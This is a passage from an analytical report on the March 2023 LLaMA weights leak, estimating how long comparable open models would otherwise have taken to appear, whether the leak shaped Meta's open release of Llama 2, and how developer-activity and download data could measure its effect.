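If Meta had kept LLaMA restricted, people without its approval would have waited 2 to 3.5 months for an open-weight model (one that anyone may download from its maker) as good as the 7B LLaMA. They would have waited 3 to 4.5 months for one as good as the 65B, and probably close to 4.5 months, until Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. That wait could have been even longer, because the leak may have been one of the reasons Meta let the public download Llama 2.

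### What else people could download

The length of the wait depends on what counts as a comparable model. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is the most useful common measure because Meta published scores on it for all sizes of LLaMA and for several rivals. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. For MPT and Falcon, the two main rivals of spring 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports either Meta's own test result or the published score, whichever was higher, so Meta seems to have treated them fairly. The scores for two Chinese models, Baichuan-7B and InternLM-7B, come from their developers.

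| Model | Weights public from | Sizes | Commercial use | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6B | Yes | – |
| GPT-NeoX | 2022 | 20B | Yes | 33.6 |
| OPT | May 2022 | Up to 66B | No | 26.1 (30B) |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Up to 176B | Yes, with some banned uses | – |
| Pythia | Early 2023 | Up to 12B | Yes | – |
| StableLM | April 2023 | 3B, 7B | Yes | – |
| OpenLLaMA | May 2023, partly trained | 7B | Yes | – |
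| MPT-7B | 5 May 2023 | 7B | Yes | 26.8 |
| Falcon | Late May 2023 | 7B, 40B | Yes, at first with royalties | 26.2, 55.4 |
| Baichuan-7B | Mid-June 2023 | 7B | Yes | About 42 |
| MPT-30B | June 2023 | 30B | Yes | 46.9 |
| InternLM-7B | Early July 2023 | 7B | Yes | About 51 |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes, for most companies | 45.3, 54.8, 68.9 |
| LLaMA, for comparison | Leaked 3 March 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | No | 35.1, 46.9, 57.8, 63.4 |

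Of the models people could already download in March, GPT-NeoX came closest to LLaMA on this exam. It scored only 1.5 points less than the smallest LLaMA, the 7B, but was three times the size. At five bits per weight, the format llama.cpp first used, GPT-NeoX would have taken up about 12.5 gigabytes. The 13B LLaMA took up about 8 gigabytes and scored 13 points higher than GPT-NeoX. The leak therefore gave people with ordinary laptops a much better model on the first day.

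### The wait for a 7B model

MosaicML, which sold tools for training AI models and is now part of Databricks, released MPT-7B on 5 May. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports results for the model and the 7B LLaMA on the same 12 tests, with no worked examples given to either. Each model came top on six, and both did better than the other open models in the comparison, which had up to 20 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MPT-7B*, MosaicML claimed to be the first to match the 7B LLaMA with an open-source model, ahead of OpenLLaMA, a Berkeley project to reproduce LLaMA from scratch. OpenLLaMA had then trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for LLaMA and MPT.

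On those 12 tests, the wait was 63 days. On MMLU it was longer, because MPT-7B scored 26.8%, barely better than guessing, and Falcon's 7B model did slightly worse. The first base model of this size in the table to beat the 7B LLaMA on MMLU was Baichuan-7B, which a Chinese start-up released in mid-June, about three and a half months after the leak. It scored about 42%, seven points more than LLaMA. InternLM-7B, from a laboratory in Shanghai, reached about 51% in early July, before Llama 2 came out.

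The other results in the Llama 2 paper suggest that the length of the delay would have depended on what people wanted to do. MPT-7B scored higher than LLaMA on writing code, 20.5 to 14.1, and about the same on reading comprehension. It scored 3.4 points lower on common-sense reasoning and 5.2 lower on general knowledge. A programmer might have been content with MPT-7B in May, while someone who mostly asked factual questions would have had more reason to wait for a later model.

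Hobbyists also wanted a chatbot rather than a base model, and MosaicML released a chat version of MPT-7B on the same day as the base model. Without the leak, they would have had this chat version about seven and a half weeks after Stanford announced Alpaca. They would also have needed software to run it, and llama.cpp would have needed new code because MPT encodes word order differently from LLaMA. Gerganov took three days to get his library working with Cerebras-GPT, so this might have added days or weeks.

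### The wait for a 65B model

The closest equivalent to the 65B LLaMA before July was Falcon 40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi’s TII unveils its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that the weights were released on 25 May. Four days later, TII announced in *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that its model had taken first place in Hugging Face's ranking of open models, ahead of the 65B LLaMA. If the ranking was right, the delay without the leak would have been 83 days.

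Other tests make this hard to believe. Falcon 40B scored 55.4% on MMLU, against 63.4% for the 65B LLaMA. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) later reported 57.0% from TII's own testing. TII's researchers suspected that Falcon did relatively badly on this exam because they had trained it mostly on web pages, with less technical material. But the gap was wider in mathematics and code, where the Llama 2 paper reported 12.6 and 15.2 for Falcon 40B, against 30.8 and 30.7 for the 65B LLaMA. In that paper, Falcon 40B was behind even the 33B LLaMA on all eight groups of tests.

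The disagreement probably comes from how people ran and selected the tests. Almazrouei and colleagues found that small changes in method can change a score a lot. Listing the possible answers inside each question of one science test raised Falcon 40B's score from 48.0 to 61.2, but lowered the much smaller Falcon 7B's from 44.6 to 24.4. A ranking based on a few tests, all run the same way, can therefore put two models in the wrong order.

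Falcon 40B is better seen as a substitute for the 33B LLaMA, though it was slightly worse. People who wanted a model of that size gained less from Llama 2, because Meta trained a 34B version but did not release it, saying it had not had time to test the model thoroughly for dangerous behaviour. The first convincing replacement for the 65B model was the 70B Llama 2.

| LLaMA model | Most generous test | Wait | On MMLU | Wait |
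|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MPT-7B, 5 May | 2.1 months | Baichuan-7B, mid-June | 3.4 months |
| 65B | Falcon 40B, 25 May | 2.7 months | Llama 2 70B, 18 July | 4.5 months |

The waits would have been this long only if the weights had stayed private until the replacement came out. A leak in April or May would have shortened them.

These estimates also apply only to people willing to use a leaked copy. A company that respected Meta's licence could not build a product on LLaMA in March, so it had to wait for MPT-7B with or without the leak. The leak may have let such a company try out ideas sooner, but it did not give the company a model it could sell any sooner. Hobbyists and researchers whom Meta had not approved gained the full two to four and a half months.

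### Whether the leak hastened MPT and Falcon

The estimates above use the actual release dates, which the leak may have affected. If it pushed other organisations to release their models sooner, the replacements would have come later without it, and the estimates are too low.

Falcon is the easiest case to judge because its development began months before the leak. Almazrouei and colleagues began building their training software in August 2022 and started training in December. The 40B model's page on Hugging Face gives the training time as two months, so TII had probably finished that model before anyone outside Meta had seen LLaMA. TII trained the 7B version in about two weeks in early March, according to Hugging Face's *Falcon-7B*, using software and data it had been preparing for months.

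The leak could still have affected when TII released Falcon and on what terms. About three months passed between the end of training and the release. The licence (TII, 2023) at first required companies to pay royalties on commercial use. TII dropped the royalties on 31 May, less than a week after the release. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (TII, 2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". Some of that demand may have come from people who had discovered local models through LLaMA, but competition from MPT-7B, which had been free for commercial use since early May, is a simpler explanation.

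The leak more plausibly influenced MPT-7B. MosaicML built the model in "only a few weeks", including preparing the data, so work on it probably began after the leak. The company also presented it as an answer to LLaMA, with similar quality and a licence that allowed commercial use.

Most of what MosaicML took from LLaMA was in Meta's paper, which described the model's design and listed its seven public sources of training data, with the share each contributed. The company Together, which rents out computing for AI, used this description to build a copy of the dataset, called RedPajama, and MosaicML drew on five parts of it. MosaicML then trained MPT-7B for 9.5 days on 440 A100 chips. That is about 100,000 chip-hours, not far from the 82,000 Meta had used for the 7B LLaMA. At two dollars an hour, it comes to about $200,000. If access had stayed restricted, the paper would still have been public,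 and another company could have used the same method at the same price.

MosaicML also had its own reasons to build a model. It had spent two years on its training software, including six months on making long runs recover from hardware faults, and it wanted customers. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, judged that the company was releasing the models mainly to show how cheap and powerful its training service was. Such advertising works best when people are excited about open models. ChatGPT had already created much of the interest, but the leak added to it and so may have brought MPT forward by some weeks.

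The leak could also have slowed work on replacements, because a hobbyist who had LLaMA had less need of OpenLLaMA. If nobody outside Meta's list had been able to get the weights, there would have been more pressure to reproduce them, and perhaps more volunteers and donated computing for the projects trying to do so. It is hard to know whether the leak slowed these projects more than the extra excitement sped them up.

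An error here would lengthen the wait for a 7B model, but Llama 2 would limit the increase if Meta still released it on the same date and terms. Suppose MPT-7B and the two Chinese models would all have come out two months later without the leak, with MPT-7B in early July and Baichuan-7B in mid-August. The shortest estimate would then rise from two months to four. The longest would rise only to four and a half, because Llama 2 would have come out before the Chinese models.

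### Whether Meta would have opened Llama 2 anyway

Meta would almost certainly have built Llama 2 without the leak. The LLaMA paper, which came out a week before the torrent, announced plans to release larger models trained on more data. Llama 2's model card dates its training from January to July 2023, so the work had begun before LLaMA was public. Zuckerberg also wanted a model for Meta's own products. According to Goldman, he quickly set up a team under Ahmad Al-Dahle after LLaMA's release in February to put generative AI into Meta's apps.

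It is unclear whether Meta would have let the public download LLaMA, but its earlier behaviour suggests that it might have. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would publish its AI work openly, and Zuckerberg replied that the company already did this with its software. Meta had since given away PyTorch, which became the most widely used software for building AI models, and React, a popular tool for making websites. It had usually released its language models openly too, though not the largest OPT model.

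Goldman traces the restriction on LLaMA to the reception of Galactica, an open model trained on scientific texts that Meta released with a public demonstration in November 2022. Galactica invented research papers and wrote confidently about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days of criticism. Asked why LLaMA was not open to all, LeCun replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face". On this account, restricted access was a temporary retreat from Meta's normal practice of open release, which the company could have resumed once the embarrassment had faded.

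Meta also had commercial reasons to give its models away. It earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI, which sells access. At an event reported in Techzine's *Meta doesn’t experience drawbacks from sharing its AI technology*, LeCun said Meta expected to earn from the products built on its models. Zuckerberg later wrote that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology, after years of having to follow Apple's and Google's rules for phone apps. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, that Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price.

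Llama 2's licence fits this explanation. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask Meta for permission, which affected the owners of Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat more than any start-up. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that a licence with such limits does not qualify. Meta evidently wanted its model to be widely used, but on terms that did not help its largest competitors.

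But these motives don't easily explain the timing. Meta already earned its money from advertising and competed with the same companies in February 2023, when it chose to restrict LLaMA, so something must have changed by July.

One difference by the time of Llama 2 was Meta's work on safety. In an interview before its release, Zuckerberg said that Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA and had since had time to make the next version safer. Asked whether it would be open, he said the question was how to do it, but he announced no decision. The Llama 2 paper describes several months of training the chat version on people's judgements of its answers, including for safety. This work gives a reason for the change in release policy that does not involve the leak, and it is consistent with Pineau's remark in April that full openness would not be responsible "today".

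Meta had also seen how many people wanted the model, and the leak clearly played some part in that. The best evidence is still LeCun's account of the weekly debates that followed the leak. Al-Dahle told Goldman that Zuckerberg consulted "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle" before deciding, which confirms there was a real debate. But only LeCun, who already favoured openness, connects the debate to the leak.

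In its announcement, Meta credited "huge demand" from researchers, citing the 100,000 requests for access, and did not mention the leak. But a company is unlikely to say that an unauthorised copy persuaded it to change its policy, so the omission is only weak evidence that the leak had no effect.

The leak may also have given Meta a less flattering reason to release Llama 2 openly. By July, anyone who wanted the first LLaMA could already get it. Rickard, in *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, described it as in reality "generally available to anyone who could click a download link". Restricting Llama 2 in the same way would have risked a second leak, which would have brought Meta the same criticism and no credit for openness. Cornwall noted that developers would now have "no need to hunt down illicit models". Meta's own Llama 2 paper listed the first LLaMA alongside BLOOM and Falcon among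 the "public releases" of language models, although it was still officially available only on application.

### The leak and the work of approved researchers

Some of the work that impressed Meta came from people who did not need the leak. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg what Meta had learned from the leak, he talked about how outsiders had fine-tuned LLaMA to make it safer and more useful, and mentioned a project at Berkeley. Researchers there were eligible for access, as were the makers of Alpaca. The Llama 2 paper cites Alpaca and Vicuna as promising attempts to match commercial chatbots, but ones that still fell short. If the restriction had held, Meta would probably have seen most of this university work anyway.

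Zuckerberg's other main example owes more to the leak. He said that programs such as llama.cpp ran LLaMA so efficiently that Meta could use much less computing for its own versions, which saved a lot of money. Gerganov might have written llama.cpp without the leak, but far fewer people would have tested and improved it, because Meta had not approved most of those who did.

The demand from businesses is harder to attribute to either the leak or researcher access. Goldman gives the examples of a law firm that wants to train its own specialised model and a healthcare company that has to control its patients' data. Meta's terms excluded both. They could have learned from Alpaca's announcement that a small model was good enough to be useful, and Stanford's public demonstration let anyone try Alpaca for eight days. But the leak let companies' engineers test LLaMA on their own machines with their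 own documents, which is a much better way to find out whether a product is possible. Approved researchers could have shown Meta that LLaMA was useful, but the leak probably added most of the evidence that companies would build on it.

### A longer wait if Llama 2 had stayed restricted

An open release of Llama 2 in July seems more likely than not even without the leak. Meta had a history of openness, a commercial interest in it and senior people arguing for it, and the safety work removed one of the main objections. The leak probably raised the chance of this, perhaps by a lot, and may have helped settle the argument by midsummer instead of later in the year.

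If Meta had restricted Llama 2 as it had LLaMA, people who wanted a match for the 7B LLaMA would have lost little, since Baichuan-7B and InternLM-7B were already out. The next replacement for the 65B model was Falcon 180B, which scored 70.6% on MMLU and was public by November 2023, at most about eight months after the leak. But it was nearly three times as large, and Almazrouei and colleagues suggest running it on eight data-centre chips, so it would have been of little use to people running models at home.

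Let *s* be the chance that Meta would have opened Llama 2 in July without the leak. Taking the full eight months for Falcon 180B, the expected wait for a large model, in months, is then roughly

4.5*s* + 8(1 − *s*)

This comes to about five and a half months if *s* is 70%, and about seven months if it is 30%. People who disagree strongly about Meta's motives should therefore differ by about a month and a half in their estimates for a large model, and hardly at all for a small one.

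Meta's decision mattered more for large models because few organisations could afford to train one and give it away. Touvron and colleagues report that training the 70B Llama 2 took 1.7 million GPU-hours, which is about 17 times as many as MPT-7B took.

### How long any influence lasted

If the leak did help persuade Meta to open Llama 2, its effects lasted much longer than the few months of early access. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 on similar terms. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times from sites such as Hugging Face. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. None of these later models contained the leaked weights, so the leak contributed to their use only if it influenced Meta's decision in 2023.

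That decision did not bind Meta for long. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source "the path forward", but his memo a year later on his plans for superintelligence did not mention open source, as Quartz pointed out. Quartz also cited a New York Times report that Meta's executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

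Cost seems to have been a large part of the reason. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argued that Meta had hoped other companies would help pay for Llama, but none would because they could already get it for free. He also called Llama 4 a mess, partly because many of the people who had started the project had left. In 2023, the 70B model cost a few million dollars in chip time, which a company of Meta's size could easily afford to spend on a model it gave away. By late 2024, Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips, and free improvements from outsiders had to justify much higher spending.

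In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in the chatbots on its own services. By then, anything the leak had taught Meta's leaders about demand for open models was no longer enough to keep Llama at the centre of the company's plans. This supports the view that Meta's commercial interests had always mattered more than the leak, since its policy changed when those interests did.

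People who run models at home now rely mainly on companies other than Meta. Chinese laboratories had taken the lead in open-weight models by 2026, and Qwen3.6-27B, the model Gerganov was using for his own coding that spring, comes from Alibaba. The leak may have helped these companies a little by leading early on to software and an audience for local models. But they could take LLaMA's design from Meta's paper, and from July 2023 they could study Llama 2 without a leaked copy. They also have their own reasons for releasing weights, so the leak probably accounts for little of today's supply of open models.

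## What measurements of developer activity can show

Researchers who work on language models became more active on GitHub after LLaMA came out, but nobody has published a measurement that separates the leak's effect from that of Meta's release. Counts of downloads and derivatives are even less useful, because most of them include activity after the release of Llama 2 in July 2023.

### Habibi's comparison

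The most careful attempt is in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a January 2025 paper by Mahyar Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University. The paper is mostly about why companies give their models away, but for one part Habibi collected the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had contributed code to research papers on language models. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI, such as the Django web framework and the Godot game engine. GitHub's count of contributions includes code changes, code reviews and bug reports.

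It would not be enough to compare the researchers' activity before and after Meta's announcement on 24 February, because holidays and many other things affect how much people code. Habibi therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that the event should not have affected. If *R* is the researchers' average activity and *C* is the comparison group's, the estimated effect is

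(*R* after − *R* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

If researchers went from 10 contributions a week to 16 while the comparison group went from 10 to 11, the estimate would be 6 − 1 = 5 extra contributions a week. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if LLaMA had not come out. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that affected only the researchers.

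For the main results, Habibi measured how far each person's activity moved from their own average before the release, in percentage terms, so that a few very busy programmers would not dominate. The main window is 21 weeks long. These are the estimated increases:

| Method | All researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly data | 120% | 135% | 89% |
| Weekly data, allowing for steady trends | 134% | 145% | 113% |
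| Weekly data, reweighted comparison | 111% | 125% | 77% |
| Daily data, ending before GPT-4 | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| Daily data, allowing for steady trends | 62% | 59% | 75% |

Habibi summarizes the results as a rise of 40–140%, although the lowest estimate for all researchers is 34%. The reweighted method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to members of the comparison group whose earlier activity resembled the researchers'. This matters because the two groups were already diverging somewhat before the release, and if researchers were pulling ahead anyway, a simple comparison would count that trend as an effect of LLaMA. Allowing for steady trends makes the estimates larger, so a constant drift can't explain the rise. But interest in language models may well have been accelerating after ChatGPT, and a linear trend would not capture that.

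The difference between academia and industry is less certain than the table suggests. The uncertainty range for the main industry estimate is roughly 10% to 168%, which includes the academic figure, and industry researchers had the larger increase in the short window. Habibi separately measured the code that researchers added to public projects. It rose clearly among academics, but the increase in industry was small enough that it could be due to chance.

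The percentages are also a poor guide to the change in total work. If one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 4 while another stays at 20, their average increase is 150%, but their combined output rises by only 14%, from 21 to 24. Similarly, total activity among the researchers Habibi studied seems to have risen by far less than 40–140%. Using plain counts, Habibi estimated 0.78 extra contributions per researcher per week. Poisson regression, another method for analysing counts, gave 1.133, which is probably a ratio, meaning about 13% more contributions. The two results are consistent if researchers had been making about six contributions a week, which is plausible for people who write code for papers.

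### Problems with the comparison

Habibi's study has no direct data on who used LLaMA, and it covers a period when research on language models was growing quickly anyway. Habibi therefore presents the results as evidence that sharing an advanced model can stimulate research, but doesn't make a strong causal claim or try to measure LLaMA's exact effect.

Another problem is that Habibi drew the researchers from a list of papers downloaded in January 2024, which included work from all of 2023. Someone who took up language models in April 2023 and published in November would count as a language-model researcher throughout, as long as they had made at least one GitHub contribution before the release. A group chosen partly for what its members did after February will tend to look busier after February, whatever caused their interest. Choosing only people who had published on language models before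 the release would avoid this.

The period before the release may also have been unusually quiet for researchers. It included January, when many universities are on holiday, and the weeks just after two major conference deadlines late that month. Professional software developers, who probably make up much of the comparison group, have less reason to follow that calendar. Habibi found that conference deadlines were unlikely to explain the later rise, because activity was just as high in the week after the main spring deadline, but this does not address whether researchers' activity was unusually low before the release.

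The method could also understate the effect, as Habibi points out, because it would subtract any increase in activity that LLaMA caused in the comparison group.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), a study of the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot, compares software packages in different programming languages, then separately compares Python packages with themselves in an earlier period. Its analysis ends at ChatGPT's release because ChatGPT also affected the comparison group. A similar study of the LLaMA leak could compare language-model researchers' activity with their own in the same weeks of 2022, which would remove the effects of holidays and of deadlines that fall at the same time each year.

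### Why the estimates cannot isolate the leak

Even if this comparison were perfect, it could at most estimate the combined effect of the release and the leak (*A* − *N* in the notation used earlier), not the leak's own contribution (*A* − *H*). Habibi does not discuss the leak, and treats Meta's announcement as the moment when the company open-sourced LLaMA. Habibi also writes that Meta supplied a fine-tuned assistant along with the base model, which was true of Llama 2 but not of the first release.

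Habibi's main estimates leave out week 0, 24 February to 2 March, the only week in which LLaMA had been released but not leaked. The short window also omits that week, so its "after" period covers only the 11 days from 3 to 13 March, all on or after the date usually given for the leak.

Researchers' activity fell sharply in week 0, then rose over the next five or six weeks before levelling off. Activity was low while access was restricted and climbed once anyone could download the weights, but this is weak evidence of the leak's effect because Meta's own approvals would have produced much the same pattern. Meta's first large batch of approvals seems to have gone out only about a day before the leak, so even daily figures could hardly be used to separate the two effects. A researcher who started a project on 6 March might have had either the leaked copy or one from Meta.

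The late approvals also cast doubt on Habibi's explanation that activity fell because researchers were busy exploring the new model. Hardly anyone outside Meta had access to it for most of that week. Researchers may have been reading the paper instead, or the fall may have had nothing to do with LLaMA. If activity can fall that much in one week for unknown reasons, one should be cautious about explaining the rise that followed.

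Other launches came at the same time. OpenAI began selling developers access to ChatGPT's model on 1 March, Stanford published the Alpaca data and code on 13 March, and GPT-4 came out the next day. Habibi's daily figures show no jump after GPT-4, which is some evidence against a large immediate effect. But the rise that Habibi attributes to LLaMA took more than a month, so GPT-4's effects could have built up just as slowly. Ending the window on 13 March excludes GPT-4 but not the 1 March launch.

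The sample is also poorly suited to studying the leak. Judging by the paper's numbers, roughly 3,500 of the 6,400 researchers worked in academia and 1,600 in industry, and the rest didn't state an employer. Many of them were eligible for Meta's approval, so the leak probably mattered less to them than to almost anyone else who wanted LLaMA. The research group leaves out most hobbyists because it includes only people who had contributed to a paper's code. Someone who spent March improving llama.cpp would not qualify through that work, and could even be in the comparison group if they had once contributed to Django. The leak could therefore have transformed hobbyists' work without changing Habibi's results, and academics' activity could have increased greatly even without the leak.

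### Downloads, stars and derivatives

The most impressive figures for LLaMA come from Meta, and hardly any of them cover the leaked model alone. In September 2023, Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) reported more than 30 million downloads of "Llama-based models" through Hugging Face. More than 10 million of these came in the previous 30 days, well after Llama 2's release, and the other 20 million or so include Llama 2's first six weeks. Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) reported that the total for all versions had passed one billion by March 2025, so about 97% of those downloads came after the September 2023 report.

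Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for one file, usually a small settings file called config.json. One user's program can add hundreds of downloads by requesting the file each time it restarts, and the count misses hobbyists who got LLaMA by torrent and never visited Hugging Face.

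The most useful snapshot is in *On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023), which collected the names of all 15,821 text-generation models on Hugging Face on 18 July 2023, the day Meta released Llama 2. The word "llama" appeared 475 times, "vicuna" 238 and "alpaca" 190. Some names contain more than one of these words, so together they cover at most 903 models, just under 6% of the total. By comparison, "gpt2" appeared 1,597 times.

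A model's name is only a rough guide to what it was built from. Some models with "llama" in the name were probably versions of OpenLLaMA, which its makers trained from scratch. But many LLaMA derivatives had names that included none of the three words. "13b" appeared 770 times. A few older models also came in that size, but MPT and Falcon did not, so the number of LLaMA derivatives was probably well above 475. Ten weeks later Meta counted more than 7,000. Llama 2 must account for some of the difference, and Meta may also have used a broader definition. It did so for GitHub, where it counted 7,000 projects "built on or mentioning Llama".

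Gao and Gao also recorded 1.02 million downloads for a 7B version of Vicuna, the fifth-highest figure on the site. This appears to be one of the complete models that LMSYS began publishing in June. These downloads probably depended on the leak, even if LMSYS got its own copy of LLaMA from Meta, because LMSYS would have been much less likely to publish the model if LLaMA's weights had still been private. However, a version of MPT-7B, which anyone could legally use, had 3.05 million downloads. So by July, a leaked base model was no longer the obvious choice for everyone who wanted a 7B chatbot, although automatic requests could have inflated either number.

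GitHub stars have similar problems. *Position* cites 58,000 stars and 9,800 forks for Meta's Llama repository as signs of the model's impact, but these totals built up over about two years. The 19,000 stars that llama.cpp had by 5 April 2023 are better evidence, because no open version of LLaMA existed yet. They show that many people were interested in running LLaMA at home that month, though starring a repository takes one click and does not require a copy of the weights.

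Download records from Hugging Face suggest that hobbyists were becoming more important before LLaMA. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model to reduce the effect of automatic requests. Among the most popular models, those made by users with no organisation had 16.5% of downloads up to the end of 2022 and 34% in 2023. The paper dates this shift from late 2022 and connects it to Stable Diffusion, which thousands of people were adapting. The share of downloads going to text-generation models fell from 21% to 11%, though the number of text models and their users may still have grown a great deal in 2023, since a share can fall in a growing market. The general rise of hobbyists on Hugging Face is therefore not evidence that the LLaMA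 leak had an effect.

### Family trees of models

Newer studies trace models to their parents, which could in principle give a better count of LLaMA's descendants than a search for names. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, but could include only the parent models that uploaders had recorded. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a dataset of about the same size, with 3.02 million recorded links, but sorts the models into families by name, so it shares some weaknesses with the 2023 snapshot.

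Missing labels can make the first LLaMA's share of models hard to measure. A table in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) lists 69 of its 1,018 models as first-generation LLaMA, 223 as Llama 2 and 217 simply as "llama". The first generation's share could be anywhere from 7% to 28%, depending on how many of those 217 belong to it.

The family trees also can't show whether a developer had Meta's permission. A model's licence is weak evidence of permission, because people with approved access didn't necessarily keep Meta's terms. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and the changes tended to be towards more permissive terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the original. The wrong licence on a LLaMA derivative may therefore reflect carelessness rather than a lack of approved access.

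*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the clearest picture of Llama's later popularity. Llama's share of new derivatives was 25% in November 2023, reached 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The data begin four months after Llama 2 came out, so the leak could have affected these figures only indirectly. The figures also exclude models that people only repackaged for local use, which is sensible for measuring new development but leaves out much of what hobbyists shared in 2023.

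### A study that could measure the leak's effect

A better study would start with Meta's approval records. For every applicant, Meta presumably has the date of the application, the decision and the date it sent the download link. It evidently kept track of this for later versions, because Meta's *future of ai built with llama* reports that licence approvals had more than doubled in six months. Researchers could match applicants to their GitHub and Hugging Face accounts, then compare people who had official access at different times:

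| Applicants | Official access | What to expect if they relied on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by 2 March | Before the leak | No reliance on the leak for access |
| Approved later | On a known date after the leak | LLaMA work begins in early March, before Meta's email |
| Refused or never answered | None | LLaMA work begins before Llama 2 |

The activity of developers who had to wait for Meta's approval would be the most informative. If they started working with LLaMA in the week of the leak and their activity didn't change when Meta's approval email arrived, they were probably using a leaked copy. If they started when the email arrived, the leak had made little difference to them. Meta presumably approved people on many different dates, so a single event such as the release of GPT-4 could not easily explain why they each started upon approval.

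The study should record all of each developer's work on language models, not only the work on LLaMA. Someone who switched from GPT-J to LLaMA in March got a better model, but the leak did not bring a new developer into the field. The study should also continue into 2024, to see whether people without early access caught up once they had Llama 2.

Many hobbyists knew they were ineligible and never applied, so a study of applicants alone would miss them. Researchers could include them by tracking everyone who had worked on tools for GPT-J, KoboldAI or Stable Diffusion before February 2023. A simple comparison between this group and approved academics would be misleading, because the two groups would have behaved differently anyway. But researchers could use download logs to find out when the group's members first got LLaMA.

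Some logs of LLaMA downloads probably still exist. Hugging Face can give organisations on its most expensive plan anonymised records of individual requests for their models, so it may have similar records for the unofficial copies of LLaMA. Cloudflare or Presser might have traffic figures for his mirror. Torrent downloads are harder to count because no single company keeps a log, but anyone monitoring the torrent in March 2023 could have estimated how many people were sharing it.

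Takedowns would provide another test. If researchers knew the hour when each unofficial copy disappeared, they could check whether fewer new LLaMA projects started in the following days. A drop would suggest that developers relied on convenient copies. No change would be harder to interpret, because developers could have used the torrent or already had the files.

Researchers would also need to establish where each project got its weights. Statistical tests can help show that one model descends from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for one such method on 455 small models. But no test of this kind could distinguish a leaked copy of LLaMA from an approved one if the weights are identical, as Di Ferrante found them to be. Developers would have to say which copy they used, and some might admit to using a leaked one only if they could stay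 anonymous.

Even with detailed records of developer activity, comparing approved researchers with hobbyists who used leaked copies would miss some of the leak's benefits, because the leak may have helped both groups. An approved professor who used llama.cpp, for example, may have gained from improvements made by people with leaked copies.

The main obstacle is probably getting the records from Meta, which promised to use applicants' details only for judging eligibility. It might have to ask applicants' permission before sharing the records, or analyse them itself and publish only totals. Without Meta, researchers could still search the history of public code on GitHub for the names of unofficial copies, such as the decapoda-research version that Alpaca-LoRA downloaded. The date of each match would show when a project began to use that copy. This would give a minimum count, because many programs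 instead had users enter the folder where they kept the weights.

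## Whether the leak changed misuse

Misuse is hard to count because the people responsible have reason to hide it. From what is publicly known, the leak gave some 4chan users and hobbyists a better tool for making racist or sexually violent chatbots. There is no clear public case of a spam, fraud or propaganda campaign that used the first LLaMA. Most of the criminal chatbots whose underlying models researchers identified in 2023 ran on OpenAI's technology.

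### The warnings

Cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted in response to the leak, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," as gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported. The Verge Today adds that he called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or money, usually with a fake message. A message that mentions the victim's job or friends is more convincing but takes a person time to write, whereas a language model could produce thousands.

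In their letter of 6 June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley added malware, privacy violations and harassment to the list. Their main evidence was that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also noted that people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. Beyond that, they mostly made predictions, writing that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model.

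They gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. Besides asking about the approved researchers, they wanted to know:

- whether Meta had assessed the risk of the weights spreading before it released them;
- what it had done in training to stop LLaMA helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime;
- how it had tracked misuse since, including fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms;
- whether it had a rule for when a model was too capable or too large to make public;
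- whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' data.

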